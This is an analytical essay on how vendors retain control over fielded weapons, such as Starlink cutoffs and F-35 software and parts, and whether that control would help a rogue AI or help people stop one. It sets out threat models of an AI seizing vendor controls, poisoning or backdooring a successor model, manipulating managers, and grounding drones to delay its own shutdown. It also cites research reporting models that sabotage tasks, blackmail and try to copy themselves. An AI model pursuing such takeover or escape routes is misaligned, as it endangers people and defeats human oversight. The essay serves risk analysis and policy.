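# Whether Vendor Control over Fielded Weapons Would Help a Rogue AI or Constrain One

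## What a vendor can still control after a weapon is delivered

Many modern weapons depend long after delivery on vendors, the companies that make them or run services they need. A drone may need a commercial satellite link to communicate with its pilot, and a fighter jet needs software, threat data and parts that few suppliers can provide. Vendors can therefore often update, restrict or cut off fielded weapons, meaning those already in military use.

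A vendor's power over delivered weapons could help or constrain a rogue AI, an AI system that pursues its own ends against the will of the people responsible for it. Such a system might capture the vendor's controls and disable whole armies through one company's computers, but people who kept those controls might use them to disable weapons that an AI had taken over. Another view is that vendors should not hold this power at all, whoever ends up using it. Much depends on what a vendor can withdraw, how fast, from whom, and what the weapon does next.

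### Four levers

A vendor can act fastest by cutting off a live service, which it supplies continuously while the weapon is in use. The most familiar example is Starlink, the satellite internet network of the American company SpaceX. Its satellites, which number more than 11,000 according to the news explainer *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?*, send broadband directly to terminals about the size of a folded newspaper. Ukrainian forces mount these terminals on drones and send the pilot's commands through the network. If SpaceX cuts the connection, the pilot immediately loses control of the drone.

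SpaceX can choose where its Starlink satellite service works. Three people told Reuters that in late September 2022 Elon Musk, who controls the company, told an engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake (Mint, *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*). Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and the hexagons for those areas went dark on an internal coverage map. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not name an error. The system behind that map is a control point, a place from which someone can change, restrict or stop many fielded weapons at once.

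SpaceX can also treat users differently according to their speed and account type. Ordinary Starlink terminals in Ukraine lose their connection above roughly 70 km/h, but special military accounts lift that cap, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). These accounts belong to Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine* reports that Starshield uses the same satellites and receivers in Ukraine as a household subscription, so two identical dishes can behave differently on the same flight. A vendor can restore a live service about as easily as cut it, although doing so does not recover drones that crashed in the meantime. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that when Starshield users met a speed limit of their own in October 2026, the threshold fell and rose again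 within days.

A weapon can still work without the vendor's network if it can receive commands another way. Most of Ukraine's short-range drones use ordinary radio and some trail a fibre-optic cable, according to Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*. For longer flights, crews have tried mobile-phone networks, chains of drones that relay radio signals, and HiSKY, an Israeli satellite provider. These all have drawbacks: phone networks cover only some areas and are easier to jam, relays delay the video, and HiSKY needs specialists on hand. Many Ukrainian drones also come configured for SpaceX's service, and changing that often means sending them back to the manufacturer, so crews may need one vendor's help to stop relying on another.

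Authorization governs who may use a service or a machine. The vendor keeps a list of accounts, licences or registered terminals, and its system checks the list before allowing access. SpaceX introduced such a list for Ukraine in February 2026 because Russian forces had been using Starlink terminals there without permission. Only listed terminals may now operate in the country, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How to complete Starlink verification*. Owners register each terminal by its kit number, its identifier and, where they have one, an account number, according to the ministry's *Countering russian drones*. The vendor can therefore cut off a single terminal or thousands at once. Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line* describes Russian terminals disconnecting en masse in the early hours of 5 February.

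A cutoff this selective is only as accurate as the list of registered terminals. Fewer than half of an estimated 200,000 terminals in Ukraine had come through government channels, DroneXL (2026) reported, and some Ukrainian units that had not registered theirs lost service along with the Russians. A defence ministry adviser cited by the Polish research centre OSW (2026) said these gaps caused Ukraine no serious trouble. The enemy can also try to get its own terminals onto the list. Russian forces advertised for Ukrainian civilians willing to register terminals in their own names, according to Thubron, in *Russian forces thrown into communications chaos after Starlink cutoff*.

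Restoring a terminal to the list took longer than removing it, and the ministry told owners to allow up to 48 hours. It assured them that a terminal blocked in a warehouse could still be added later. Russian units could fall back on fibre-optic lines, wifi bridges and digital radio modems, which were slower or less convenient. The cutoff worked quickly because the check happens in SpaceX's network, where the company can change which terminals are allowed at any time. If a weapon instead checked a licence stored in its own memory, the vendor could not change that licence until the weapon next made contact.

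Control through software and data updates takes effect more slowly. Vendors send new software and data to weapons in use through an update channel. A weapon that stops receiving updates keeps working as it did after the last one, but it becomes less effective as the enemy changes its radars and missiles and the weapon's files no longer match them. When Washington suspended military aid to Ukraine in 2025, it could not switch off the F-16 fighters that Ukraine already had, but The Independent's *Do US F-35 jets have a 'kill switch'?* pointed out that it could decline to update the AN/ALQ-131, the jamming equipment those jets use against Russian air defences.

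The speed of that decline depends on how soon the enemy changes something that matters. Because the supplier prepares much of the data country by country, it can withhold files from a single customer, but it can hardly target a particular battle or afternoon. It can reverse the refusal by sending the missing files. Unlike with a satellite link, a vendor can also use this channel to put something into the weapon, as well as to hold something back. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* raises the concern that an attacker inside the support network of the F-35, an American stealth fighter, might feed in false information or disrupt parts of the jet's operations.

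Withholding spare parts and maintenance takes even longer to have an effect. The weapon keeps working until a component fails and the operator's stock runs out, and even then mechanics can strip one aircraft to keep another flying. The delay is shorter for complicated machines. TWZ notes that many of the F-35's electronic boxes stay sealed for export-control reasons, so operators must send them to designated facilities, and nobody in the user's country knows how to repair them.

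GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the share of time in which the jets could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 to 44 percent between fiscal years 2021 and 2025. Known problems included missing spares and heavy reliance on contractors, though nobody was deliberately withholding anything from the fleet. These figures don't show how fast a real embargo would ground an air force, but they suggest that its jets probably couldn't keep flying for long.

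As with updates, a supplier can withhold parts from a particular country but can't target a group much smaller than that. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and it withheld jets and parts that Turkey had paid for. Restoring the supply of parts is also slow, because somebody has to make and ship them, and GAO found that manufacturers of key parts were already short of capacity.

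### One drone, built two ways

Each of these controls works by taking away something the weapon happens to need. A designer can also deliberately build in a way to stop the weapon, using either remote disablement or expiring permission. With remote disablement, the weapon works until it receives a signal to stop. With expiring permission, it works only while somebody regularly renews an authorization.

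A hypothetical drone could be built in both versions. The version with expiring permission has a 24-hour authorization that the vendor renews every hour while the link is up, so on an ordinary day no pilot could tell it from the other version.

| Event | Remote disablement | Expiring permission |
|---|---|---|
| The link fails | The drone keeps working, and no stop signal can reach it | The drone keeps working for 23 to 24 hours, then stops |
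| The vendor orders a stop | The drone stops when the signal arrives | The vendor refuses the next renewal, and the drone stops within 24 hours |
| The vendor falls silent | The drone keeps working indefinitely | The drone stops within 24 hours, and so does every other drone of its kind |

If a vendor falls silent, a drone that it can disable remotely keeps working, but a drone that needs its renewals eventually stops. The drone cannot detect whether the vendor has gone bankrupt, a missile has hit its data centre, or an intruder has locked its staff out. An army that depends on renewals therefore cannot keep using its drones after losing its supplier unless it can issue the renewals itself.

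Suppose a drone needs the vendor's permission to operate, and that permission lasts T hours and is renewed every r hours. If renewals stop, the drone keeps working for between T − r and T hours, whether the vendor has refused to renew or the unit using the drone has lost contact. Shortening T lets the vendor disable the drone sooner, but it also lets an enemy who can jam the renewals do the same. At the extreme, a drone that cannot fly without a constant link behaves as if its permission lasted a few seconds.

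Designers can combine the two methods, such as by requiring monthly permission and adding a stop signal for emergencies. They also have to decide what "stop" means for a machine in mid-air, which could land, return home, or finish its flight and then stay grounded. Under Ukraine's Starlink list, which combines the methods differently, a terminal is off until somebody registers it. The ministry mentions no renewal in its instructions, so a registered terminal then works until SpaceX blocks it.

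### Stopping, degrading and steering

"Kill switch" popularly means any way to disable equipment from a distance, but people use the term for very different acts. Stopping a weapon makes it useless. Degrading it leaves it working but more likely to miss or be shot down. Steering it means deciding where it goes and what it fires at.

The argument over the F-35 in March 2025 shows how easily people confuse stopping a weapon, steering it and degrading it. The United States had just cut off aid to Ukraine, and European newspapers asked whether it could also disable the fighters it had sold to allies. Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that it could, and the Swiss defence department ruled out both remote control and remote blocking. TWZ, which collected these replies, knew of no evidence for a dedicated switch. On 18 March, according to the website of Lockheed Martin, the jet's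 maker, the Pentagon office that runs the programme declared: "There is no kill switch." A spokesman for the German arms company Hensoldt had called the switch "more than just a rumour", but offered no evidence. The denials all concern stopping or steering the jet. There was little disagreement that the United States could degrade it. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’* (2025) that the United States cannot take control of the jet remotely, but that cutting it off from American maintenance, parts and computer networks would quickly hobble it. Without software updates it could still fly, but enemy air defences would be much more likely to shoot it down. The Swiss ministry conceded that no advanced Western fighter is fully independent of American secure data links and GPS. Much of the F-35's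 dependence comes from ALIS and its successor ODIN, the network that manages the jet's logistics and loads its mission data. Only Israel has negotiated the right to operate outside it, and Israel still needs parts from abroad. Pettyjohn's "quickly" is a judgement, since neither she nor TWZ estimates how long the decline would take. A Dutch official has also claimed that one could "jailbreak" the jet like an iPhone, as Business Standard's *Dutch official's 'jailbreak' remark on US F-35 fighter jet sparks fears* reported.

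Stopping a weapon takes less access than steering it, because a weapon needs many things at once and losing any one of them may stop it. A satellite operator can drop all of a drone's traffic without being able to read it. To steer the same drone, the operator would have to send commands that the drone accepts as its pilot's. If the pilot and drone authenticate their messages with keys that only they hold, even controlling every satellite in the network would not let the operator do this. The operator would also need the drone's video, or some other way of knowing where it was. In October 2026, according to Hindustan Times, Ukrainian drones that lost their Starshield connection drifted until they crashed, so whoever imposed the limit that cut them off could bring them down but could not choose where.

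The update channel is the most likely way around this. Someone who could install new software on a drone might replace the code that checks the keys or the code that selects the target. They would still need detailed knowledge of the weapon, a way past its checks on new software, and a way to test the result. In a crewed aircraft, the pilot may also notice. This is reasoning from how networked machines generally work, not a finding about any one weapon. So evidence that a vendor can ground a fleet is weak evidence that the vendor, or an intruder in its systems, could use that fleet to attack someone.

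### Whose hand and whose authority

The people who can operate a control often don't have the right to decide its use. The vendor's engineers operate it, while the vendor's government can influence its use through export law, contracts and political pressure. The buyer legally owns the weapon and is entitled to whatever it was promised in the contract.

Control over a delivered weapon can be divided in quite different ways. With the Starlink list, the Ukrainian government collects the applications and SpaceX's network does the blocking. With the F-35, American policy forbids partner countries to test their own mission data independently outside the continental United States, although those countries pay the whole cost of the unit that prepares it. Lockheed Martin's control of key data rights also limits who may repair which parts. TWZ adds that using the support network to ground an ally's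 jets would breach the contract and may not be feasible. Switzerland says that it needs nobody's consent to use its weapons in its own defence, but the legal right to use them does not guarantee a supply of spare parts.

A single government can also have power over several vendors. Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued in the case of the F-35 that an air force that relies on the United States for targeting, long-range communications and munitions has bigger worries than its mission data. Buyers have the most influence before they sign. Israel negotiated its exemption, and the United Arab Emirates suspended a purchase of 50 F-35s in 2021, citing "sovereign operational restrictions" among its reasons. Britain asked for its own laboratory to reprogram the jet's data, but the United States refused in 2009.

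Starshield has the least clear division of control. Formally, SpaceX operates the service and the Pentagon controls it. Ukrainian troops use it, and Militarnyi's sources say Germany pays for the current contract. After the speed limit appeared, Musk said that such decisions belonged to the US military and ultimately to President Trump, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that they belonged to SpaceX. *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?* notes that Reuters traced the order to the White House and the Wall Street Journal traced it to Musk. A US government source told Hindustan Times that the decision had bypassed the Pentagon, and that service was partly restored only after the Pentagon sent SpaceX a notice of non-compliance. If that account is right, the Pentagon could not prevent the change despite its formal control, and its remedy was to notify SpaceX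 and wait for it to act.

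## The case that vendor control would help a rogue AI

An AI that held SpaceX's controls would have the same advantage over any army that relied on the company as SpaceX reportedly had over the Pentagon in the Starshield dispute. By taking over just one company's systems, it could stop or weaken thousands of weapons without fighting any of them. Descriptions of attacks on whole fleets of weapons mainly concern human attackers, and there is little about vendors' controls over weapons in the literature on AI systems acting for themselves, so applying the fleet attacks to a rogue AI takes some inference.

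### Many robots, one server

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) notes that altering a few pixels in an image of a stop sign may make a self-driving car misread it, even though a person would still see a stop sign. That might crash one car. But if a single AI system on a central server controls many robots, or if many robots run identical AI systems and receive the same input, one attack could make them all fail at once. The paper's worst case is an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons, which could lead to large-scale friendly fire or strikes on civilians.

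An attacker who breaks into a central server can compromise every robot that the server controls. Even without a server, whatever fools one robot will fool the others if they run identical copies of the same software. A vendor's update channel creates both weaknesses, because it keeps the copies identical and gives an intruder a way to reach them all. This point about update channels is an inference from Brundage and colleagues' 2018 argument. They considered only attacks by people and organisations, but machines that share a server will fail together whether a person or an AI attacks it.

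They also explained why centralising can be worth the risk. Google's spam filter protects people better than filters they might build themselves, because Google can learn from a huge amount of data and keep improving one filter for everybody. In the same way, a weapons vendor can fix a flaw across a whole fleet with one update. But an attacker who compromises the central system can do much more damage.

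### Forethought's hacking path

A fuller account of how hacked weapons could bring down a government comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. It describes several ways for a small group to seize power. The one that matters most here is hacking, which goes roughly like this:

1. Armies widely deploy fully autonomous weapons that can replace soldiers. Forethought concedes that this hasn't happened yet. Hackers can already get into military systems, but those systems aren't autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup.
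2. A few people gain far better cyber capabilities than anyone else, because the leading AI project keeps its most dangerous models from everyone but them.
3. The weapons turn out to share flaws. If one project's AI designs most of them, and does so in a hurry, it may reuse the same techniques and software. A small number of vulnerabilities could then open up most of the autonomous force.
4. The group attacks many systems at once, disabling some and taking control of others.
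5. It uses the weapons it has seized while the rest of the military cannot respond. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening.

In Forethought's illustration, a president shares exclusive access to the best cyber tools with a small group of senior officials. When the legislature opposes him, he hacks the army's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law.

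Stopping a weapon is easier than steering it, so an attacker could probably disable more weapons than it could steer. Forethought's plan allows for this, which makes it less demanding than it first appears. A group that could steer only a small part of the force might still win if it could stop most of the rest.

A vendor's controls would make such an attack even easier. Forethought's attackers have to find flaws that the weapons happen to share, but an update channel or a list of permitted users is designed to reach all of the weapons, so anyone who captured either could skip much of the search. This too is an inference, because Forethought's hacking path does not depend on vendors' controls. Forethought's report does warn, however, that a government and military dependent on a single AI provider would have a single point of failure.

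Forethought focuses on people using AI. It discusses an AI acting for itself mainly as a later stage, in which plotters might unwittingly rely on systems that only appear to share their aims, and the coup might succeed for a while before those systems seized power themselves.

An AI following the same path without human plotters would have to supply what they contribute. The president in the illustration has a motive, and his office gives him access to the best models. A rogue AI would need an aim that taking over the weapons would serve, and enough computing power and freedom from monitoring to prepare the attack. If many copies took part, they would have to cooperate without any of them revealing the plan. Some officials will also obey the president afterwards because he can claim to be the lawful head of state. An AI has no such claim, so it would need either a human to front for it or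 enough force that it didn't need officials' consent. However, it might need fewer human accomplices, which would lower the risk that one of them would confess.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on Cold Takes, the researcher Holden Karnofsky assumes that AI systems coordinate against humanity and asks whether they could win. One option he lists is for the AIs to infiltrate computer systems until they can "disable or control most others' equipment". This is close to the idea of a rogue AI capturing vendors' controls, but he doesn't work out which systems the AIs would need.

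### How an AI could come to hold the controls

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) uses the term "supplier boundary control" for the risk that a vendor's policies, update decisions or withdrawal of service change what a sovereign military can do in practice. Its example is Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models. The Pentagon treated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed over limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The paper is about companies exercising this power, but an AI that ran a vendor's systems would inherit it. If the vendor sells AI, the model it sells might even be the same one that runs its operations.

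An AI could get hold of these controls by breaking in, by already doing the vendor's engineering and operations, or by influencing the vendor's managers.

An intruder might gain control of a weapon through a vendor employee's account, without defeating the weapon's own defences. Brundage and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot whose manufacturer guarantees that nobody can hack it, and attackers who target the employee who manages it. An AI system works out from her online profile that she likes model trains, she opens a brochure that contains malware, and the malware steals her password when she next logs in to the robot's console. Anyone who buys the password can then take over the robot. At a weapons maker, the equivalent employee would be an engineer who can approve an update or change the list of permitted terminals, and that engineer's password might give access to a whole fleet. Staff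 could still revoke the stolen access if they noticed in time.

An AI that a vendor already uses does not need to break into the vendor's systems. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that governments and their contractors should guard against AI models much as they guard against trusted employees. The memo comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. It defines an insider risk by authorized access to something important and actions that damage national security, whether or not the insider intends harm.

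There is fairly strong evidence that the military readily gives AI models access to sensitive systems. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models now run on the Pentagon's classified networks and that its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. Agents that staff create on the platform may work with some of the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The National Security Agency reportedly uses AI models to look for exploitable flaws. This evidence doesn't show that any AI can push an update to a weapon.

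One of the memo's human precedents is close to the case of a captured vendor. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for the city of San Francisco, denied the city administrative control over parts of its fibre-optic network. He could do this without hacking anything because his job was to run the network.

There is less evidence about what AI models would do with such a position. In research settings, models have sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and secretly used prohibited tools. Pistillo and colleagues caution that behaviour in these adversarial tests may not carry over to real use. Their point that most insider-risk rules define an insider as a person is better supported, and it means a contractor could follow those rules carefully and still have no programme for monitoring its AI models.

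Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, imagine how an AI might gain this kind of position in an army. A defence ministry hires a vendor to run its supply chains with an AI agent that has access to inventories, procurement, transport and budgets. The agent reroutes supplies according to its own threat assessments, and its explanations satisfy its overseers. Within six months, the ministry depends on it so heavily that overriding it would disrupt operations. When fighting starts, forward positions run short of supplies. This is the slowest of a vendor's means of control, and the agent uses only the access that the ministry granted.

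Bollinger and colleagues say that every capability in their scenario already exists. But their agent causes harm because the measures people set for it to optimise don't match what the ministry needs, not because it is hostile to the army. The scenario is therefore better evidence that an AI could gain a vendor's controls than that it would use them against the vendor's customers.

War may lead armies to grant this access sooner. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) proposes that conflict heightens decision-makers' sense of threat, which makes them value speed and autonomy more and accept riskier permissions for AI systems, such as access to sensitive military data. A misaligned system, whose goals differ from what its developers or users intended, could use those permissions to understand its surroundings, gain power and pursue hidden aims. The paper treats both the heightened sense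 of threat and its effect on permissions as hypotheses that still need testing.

The trouble could also start before the AI reaches the arms maker. Companies that build the most advanced models are delegating a growing share of their own research to AI agents. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), there is a significant chance that a misaligned agent will eventually do some of this work with permissions like an employee's. Such an agent could poison its successor's training data or leave the successor with a backdoor, a hidden weakness that somebody can exploit later. If an arms maker then put the successor to work on its updates, it would itself be giving a sabotaged model access to them. Even excellent security at the arms maker might not help, because the sabotage would have happened at another company.

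**Influencing managers.** An AI could also influence the people who hold the controls. Elon Musk reportedly cut Starlink coverage near Kherson with a single order, and an AI that could persuade or frighten someone in his position wouldn't need to break into the vendor's systems. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky imagines AIs threatening political leaders and chief executives, and promising to treat their allies well once the AIs are in charge.

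An AI system could also gain influence simply because people trust its advice. A manager might ask it whether an update is safe to release and, after a hundred good answers, stop checking. Bollinger and colleagues found, in several parts of their research, the concern that as agents prove useful, operators will review their work less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Forethought describes a related danger in which plotters hack an AI adviser that most of a military relies on and have it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support. An adviser shared by several vendors could mislead all their managers in the same way.

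### One vendor or five

How much an AI gains by capturing a vendor depends partly on how much of the army that vendor serves. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 10 percent chance of capturing any given vendor. If one vendor serves the whole army, the army has a 10 percent chance of losing its whole force.

Now suppose that five vendors each serve a fifth of the force, and that the capture of one makes the capture of another no more likely. To lose at least 80 percent, the army must lose either four vendors or all five. The chance of that is

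5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00046,

or about 0.05 percent. The expected loss is still 10 percent of the force, because every weapon still has a 10 percent chance of belonging to a captured vendor. Using five vendors makes a near-total loss very rare, but it makes smaller losses more common. The chance of losing at least a fifth of the force rises from 10 percent to 41 percent.

These figures change if the vendors have something in common. For example, they might all use the same software, with a 2 percent chance that the AI finds a flaw in it and captures all five at once. The table keeps each vendor's overall risk at 10 percent, so only the connection between them varies.

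| Arrangement | Expected loss | Chance of losing at least 20% of the force | Chance of losing at least 80% of the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Five independent vendors | 10% | 41% | 0.05% |
| Five vendors with a 2% risk from shared code | 10% | 36% | 2% |
| Five vendors that stand or fall with one AI model | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A 2 percent risk from shared code makes the loss of at least 80 percent of the force about 44 times as likely as with independent vendors. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared code, so adding a sixth or seventh vendor that used it would barely reduce the risk.

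A shared AI model could remove the benefit of buying from several vendors. If the same model does the engineering at all five vendors and turns against them, the army is no safer from a near-total loss than it would be with one. Forethought makes this point about secret loyalties, where somebody builds an AI to serve a hidden master. It argues that having several providers of military AI is not enough if they all use systems from one AI project, because that project might subvert everything they produce. An army that buys from several vendors for safety would therefore have to ask which AI models they use.

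The 0.05 percent is also doubtful because all five vendors face the same attacker. The original 10 percent may mostly reflect uncertainty about how capable the AI is. An AI that can get into one well-defended company can probably get into others, and Forethought thinks a big lead in cyber capabilities might let attackers find many flaws in a wide variety of systems at the same time. The five captures would then tend to happen together even if the vendors shared no code. Separate vendors give better protection against local failures, such as one careless engineer or one manager who gives in to blackmail.

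The calculation also assumes that a single large vendor is no harder to capture than a small one. Brundage and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, since centralisation lets a defender concentrate data and expertise. If a single vendor could get its risk of capture below 10 percent, the army it supplies would have a lower expected loss than one supplied by five vendors. But the single vendor would have to become more than 200 times less likely to be captured to match five truly independent vendors on the chance of losing at least 80 percent of the army.

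### A paralysed army is not a conquered country

The main objection to this case is that disabling weapons doesn't give an AI control of a country. Soldiers would still have rifles and older equipment that no vendor can switch off. Some units would find substitutes, as Russian troops could after losing Starlink. A vendor's controls also affect only its own customers, so armies that bought elsewhere could still fight. The vendor's engineers would be trying to restore service, and people could try to shut down the computers running the AI.

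Karnofsky writes that if it became obvious that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or switch off the few areas where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore need at least one place where they could safely run servers and factories. They might recruit people to rent or buy property for them, or hide on a company's own servers while appearing to do its work. From there they would have to earn money, develop weapons and build enough robots or other equipment to win.

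He thinks sheer numbers could make this possible. By his rough calculation, whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Those copies would still need buildings, electricity and physical equipment, and capturing a weapons vendor would supply little of this. Vendor control alone therefore looks like a weak route to taking over a country.

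The ability to disable weapons becomes much more useful to an AI that has some other force available. That force might be weapons the AI had seized, a human faction working with it, or even a foreign army that had been waiting for an opportunity and knew nothing about the AI. The battalions in Forethought's historical comparison succeeded because the rest of the army didn't intervene, and a paralysis would only have to last until the other force had finished. Forethought adds that coups often succeed by making their success look inevitable, and soldiers whose weapons had all just stopped working might well believe they had already lost.

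An AI that captured one of five independent vendors might seize a fifth of the force. That is far more than a few battalions, but the other four-fifths could still fight it. The AI would do much better if a flaw shared across vendors let it disable the other weapons too, even if it couldn't control any of them.

A rogue AI might also use the vendor's controls to delay being shut down. If soldiers were on their way to the data centre where it was running, grounding their drones and cutting their communications could give it time to copy itself elsewhere. A few hours might be enough, and it would not need to hold any territory.

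## The case that vendor control would give people an off-switch

If an AI seized an army's weapons while people still held the vendors' controls, those people could cut the satellite link or refuse the permission the weapons needed. The idea of disabling captured weapons this way predates its application to AI, and its best-known version is about an insurgent group.

### Zittrain's proposal

In the summer of 2014 the Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and three army divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment, including helicopters, anti-aircraft cannons and M1 Abrams tanks. It soon used these weapons to take the Mosul Dam from outgunned Kurdish fighters. The United States then bombed the equipment it had supplied and sent more to the Kurds. Jonathan Zittrain, who directed Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society, responded in Scientific American with an essay titled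 *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*. Apple had recently given iPhone owners a way to disable stolen phones, and thefts had fallen sharply. Zittrain asked why far more dangerous devices had nothing similar.

His candidates for a switch were "medium and heavy weaponry". In a Popular Science interview, *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, he listed these as tanks, anti-aircraft missiles, helicopters and jets. He thought the world already had too many small arms for a switch on them to make much difference. In his main design, a weapon's permission to operate would expire unless a coded "renew" signal from any of several satellites extended it. Renewal would be routine unless somebody had stolen the weapon.

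Zittrain considered three possible holders of the switch. The simplest was the army that received the weapons, which would have let Iraq disable the tanks it had lost. Giving the switch to the government that supplied them was more radical, and would turn weapons from a product into a service. He also imagined giving it to the UN Security Council, although he expected vetoes to block most attempts to use it. He didn't propose leaving the decision to the manufacturer.

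Popular Science asked what would stop an armed group from "jailbreaking" a weapon, or removing the lock as some phone owners remove Apple's restrictions. Zittrain conceded that no safeguard is foolproof and that, to a hacker, physical access to the equipment often means "game over". He preferred to ask how much time and effort breaking the lock would take. If mechanics needed three months to unlock a tank, for example, its original owners might have retaken the city by then.

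Commenters on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog post *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014) were mostly scornful. One asked how an army would prevent the enemy from using the switch while the army still had the weapons. Another thought an enemy would eventually learn to fake the stop signal, whether through a flaw, a bribed or blackmailed insider, or a hack of the weapons contractor. The same reader predicted that any switch would work only once, because whoever survived its first use would remove it from their weapons. The comments are mostly pseudonymous, but a hacked contractor poses the same danger as a captured vendor.

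Zittrain had already said he worried about this more than about the switch failing when someone needed it. He told Popular Science that an expiry date would help, since a hacker could at most keep a weapon running past its date. This seems too optimistic, because a hacker who jammed the renewals or took over the office that issued them could stop weapons that nobody had stolen.

De Luce (2011) interviewed specialists for the AFP news agency article *High-tech weapons sow fears of chip sabotage*. They knew of no evidence for remote kill switches outside nuclear weapons. They expected a switch to be costly and doubted that many defence companies would want to put a vulnerable link in their own products. Vendors have since gained much of the power a kill switch would give them, through satellite links and software support that customers wanted for other reasons.

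Zittrain wrote about captured weapons and did not mention AI, but much of his reasoning still applies, including his point that a lock can be useful even if it only delays whoever has the weapon. However, the Islamic State and a rogue AI would have nearly opposite strengths. The insurgents had the tanks and people who could take them apart, but probably no way into an American supplier's computers. An AI might get into those computers easily but have nobody on the ground to take a weapon apart. A physical lock that a mechanic could remove in an afternoon might therefore hold up well against an AI, but a well-encrypted renewal signal would be useless if the AI controlled the server that sent it.

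### What American policy requires

The United States already requires some means of stopping its autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Department of Defense's main directive on these weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Designers must also give trained operators clear procedures for turning a weapon's functions on and off. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from its operator.

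The directive does not require that anyone outside the unit be able to stop the weapon. An operator's switch is a sensible protection against one malfunctioning machine. It would help much less if an AI had taken over the unit's control station, because the stop command would have to pass through the system the AI controlled.

One of the directive's tests comes closer to outside control. Before the military fields most new kinds of autonomous weapon, senior officials must verify that engineers can reprogram them fast enough to correct any unintended behaviour. In practice this may well mean an update channel run by the vendor, but the directive doesn't specify who must do the reprogramming or from where.

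On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 directive, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, so a new version may already have replaced it. The update is supposed to account for AI's growing capabilities, and the memorandum also calls for AI systems to "respect the chain of command", as AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported.

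The same memorandum could rule out a vendor-held switch. It calls for contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable or materially modify a military AI system. The White House's own summary, as Gokmen (2026) reported in *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise*, said that nobody should be able to do this "without prior approval". The memorandum's wording would bar a vendor from having a switch at all, but the summary's looser wording might let it keep one that it could use only with the government's permission.

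Operators may also have less chance to intervene in future. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates that fast-moving wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions. If that changed, a switch outside the unit might sometimes be the only one a person could reach in time.

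### Who needs the weapons to work

An AI that wanted to rule by force would need weapons that moved, aimed and fired on its orders for as long as it meant to rule. The people resisting it would have an easier task, because they would only need to stop those weapons, and stopping a weapon takes less access than steering it. They wouldn't have to find the AI's servers or regain control of any drones. Even withholding spare parts would help, because the AI's force would shrink month by month unless it could make the parts itself.

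This asymmetry is an inference from how vendors' controls work. The closest published reasoning is in Vermeer's (2025) *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND. Vermeer asks whether a nuclear attack on electronics would harm the AI's ability to reach its goals more than it would harm humanity's efforts to survive. A mass shutdown of weapons has to pass the same test, and it won't always, because an AI with its own forces would gain if everyone else's stopped.

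Suppose vendors can stop a share *a* of the AI's weapons and a share *p* of the army's. If every vendor stops everything it can, the AI keeps 1 − *a* of its force and the army keeps 1 − *p*. The balance therefore moves in the army's favour only if *a* is larger than *p*. The table starts with 600 weapons for the AI and 400 for the army, and treats them all as equally useful.

| Share that vendors can stop | Vendors stop both sides' weapons | People stop only the AI's | The AI stops only the army's |
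|---|---|---|---|
| AI 90%, army 50% | AI 60, army 200 | AI 60, army 400 | AI 600, army 200 |
| AI 50%, army 50% | AI 300, army 200 | AI 300, army 400 | AI 600, army 200 |
| AI 50%, army 90% | AI 300, army 40 | AI 300, army 400 | AI 600, army 40 |

If the AI depends more on vendors than the army does, a general shutdown gives a losing army more than three times the AI's force. But if the army depends more on them, the same shutdown leaves the AI with more than seven times the army's force. People would then do better not to use the switch unless they could shut down only the AI's weapons, in which case the army's own dependence would not matter.

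An AI at the start of a revolt would probably be the more dependent side. It would have no factories, and most of the weapons it could seize over a network would be ones that somebody else could also reach that way. It would become less dependent if it built its own robots or recruited people with older weapons.

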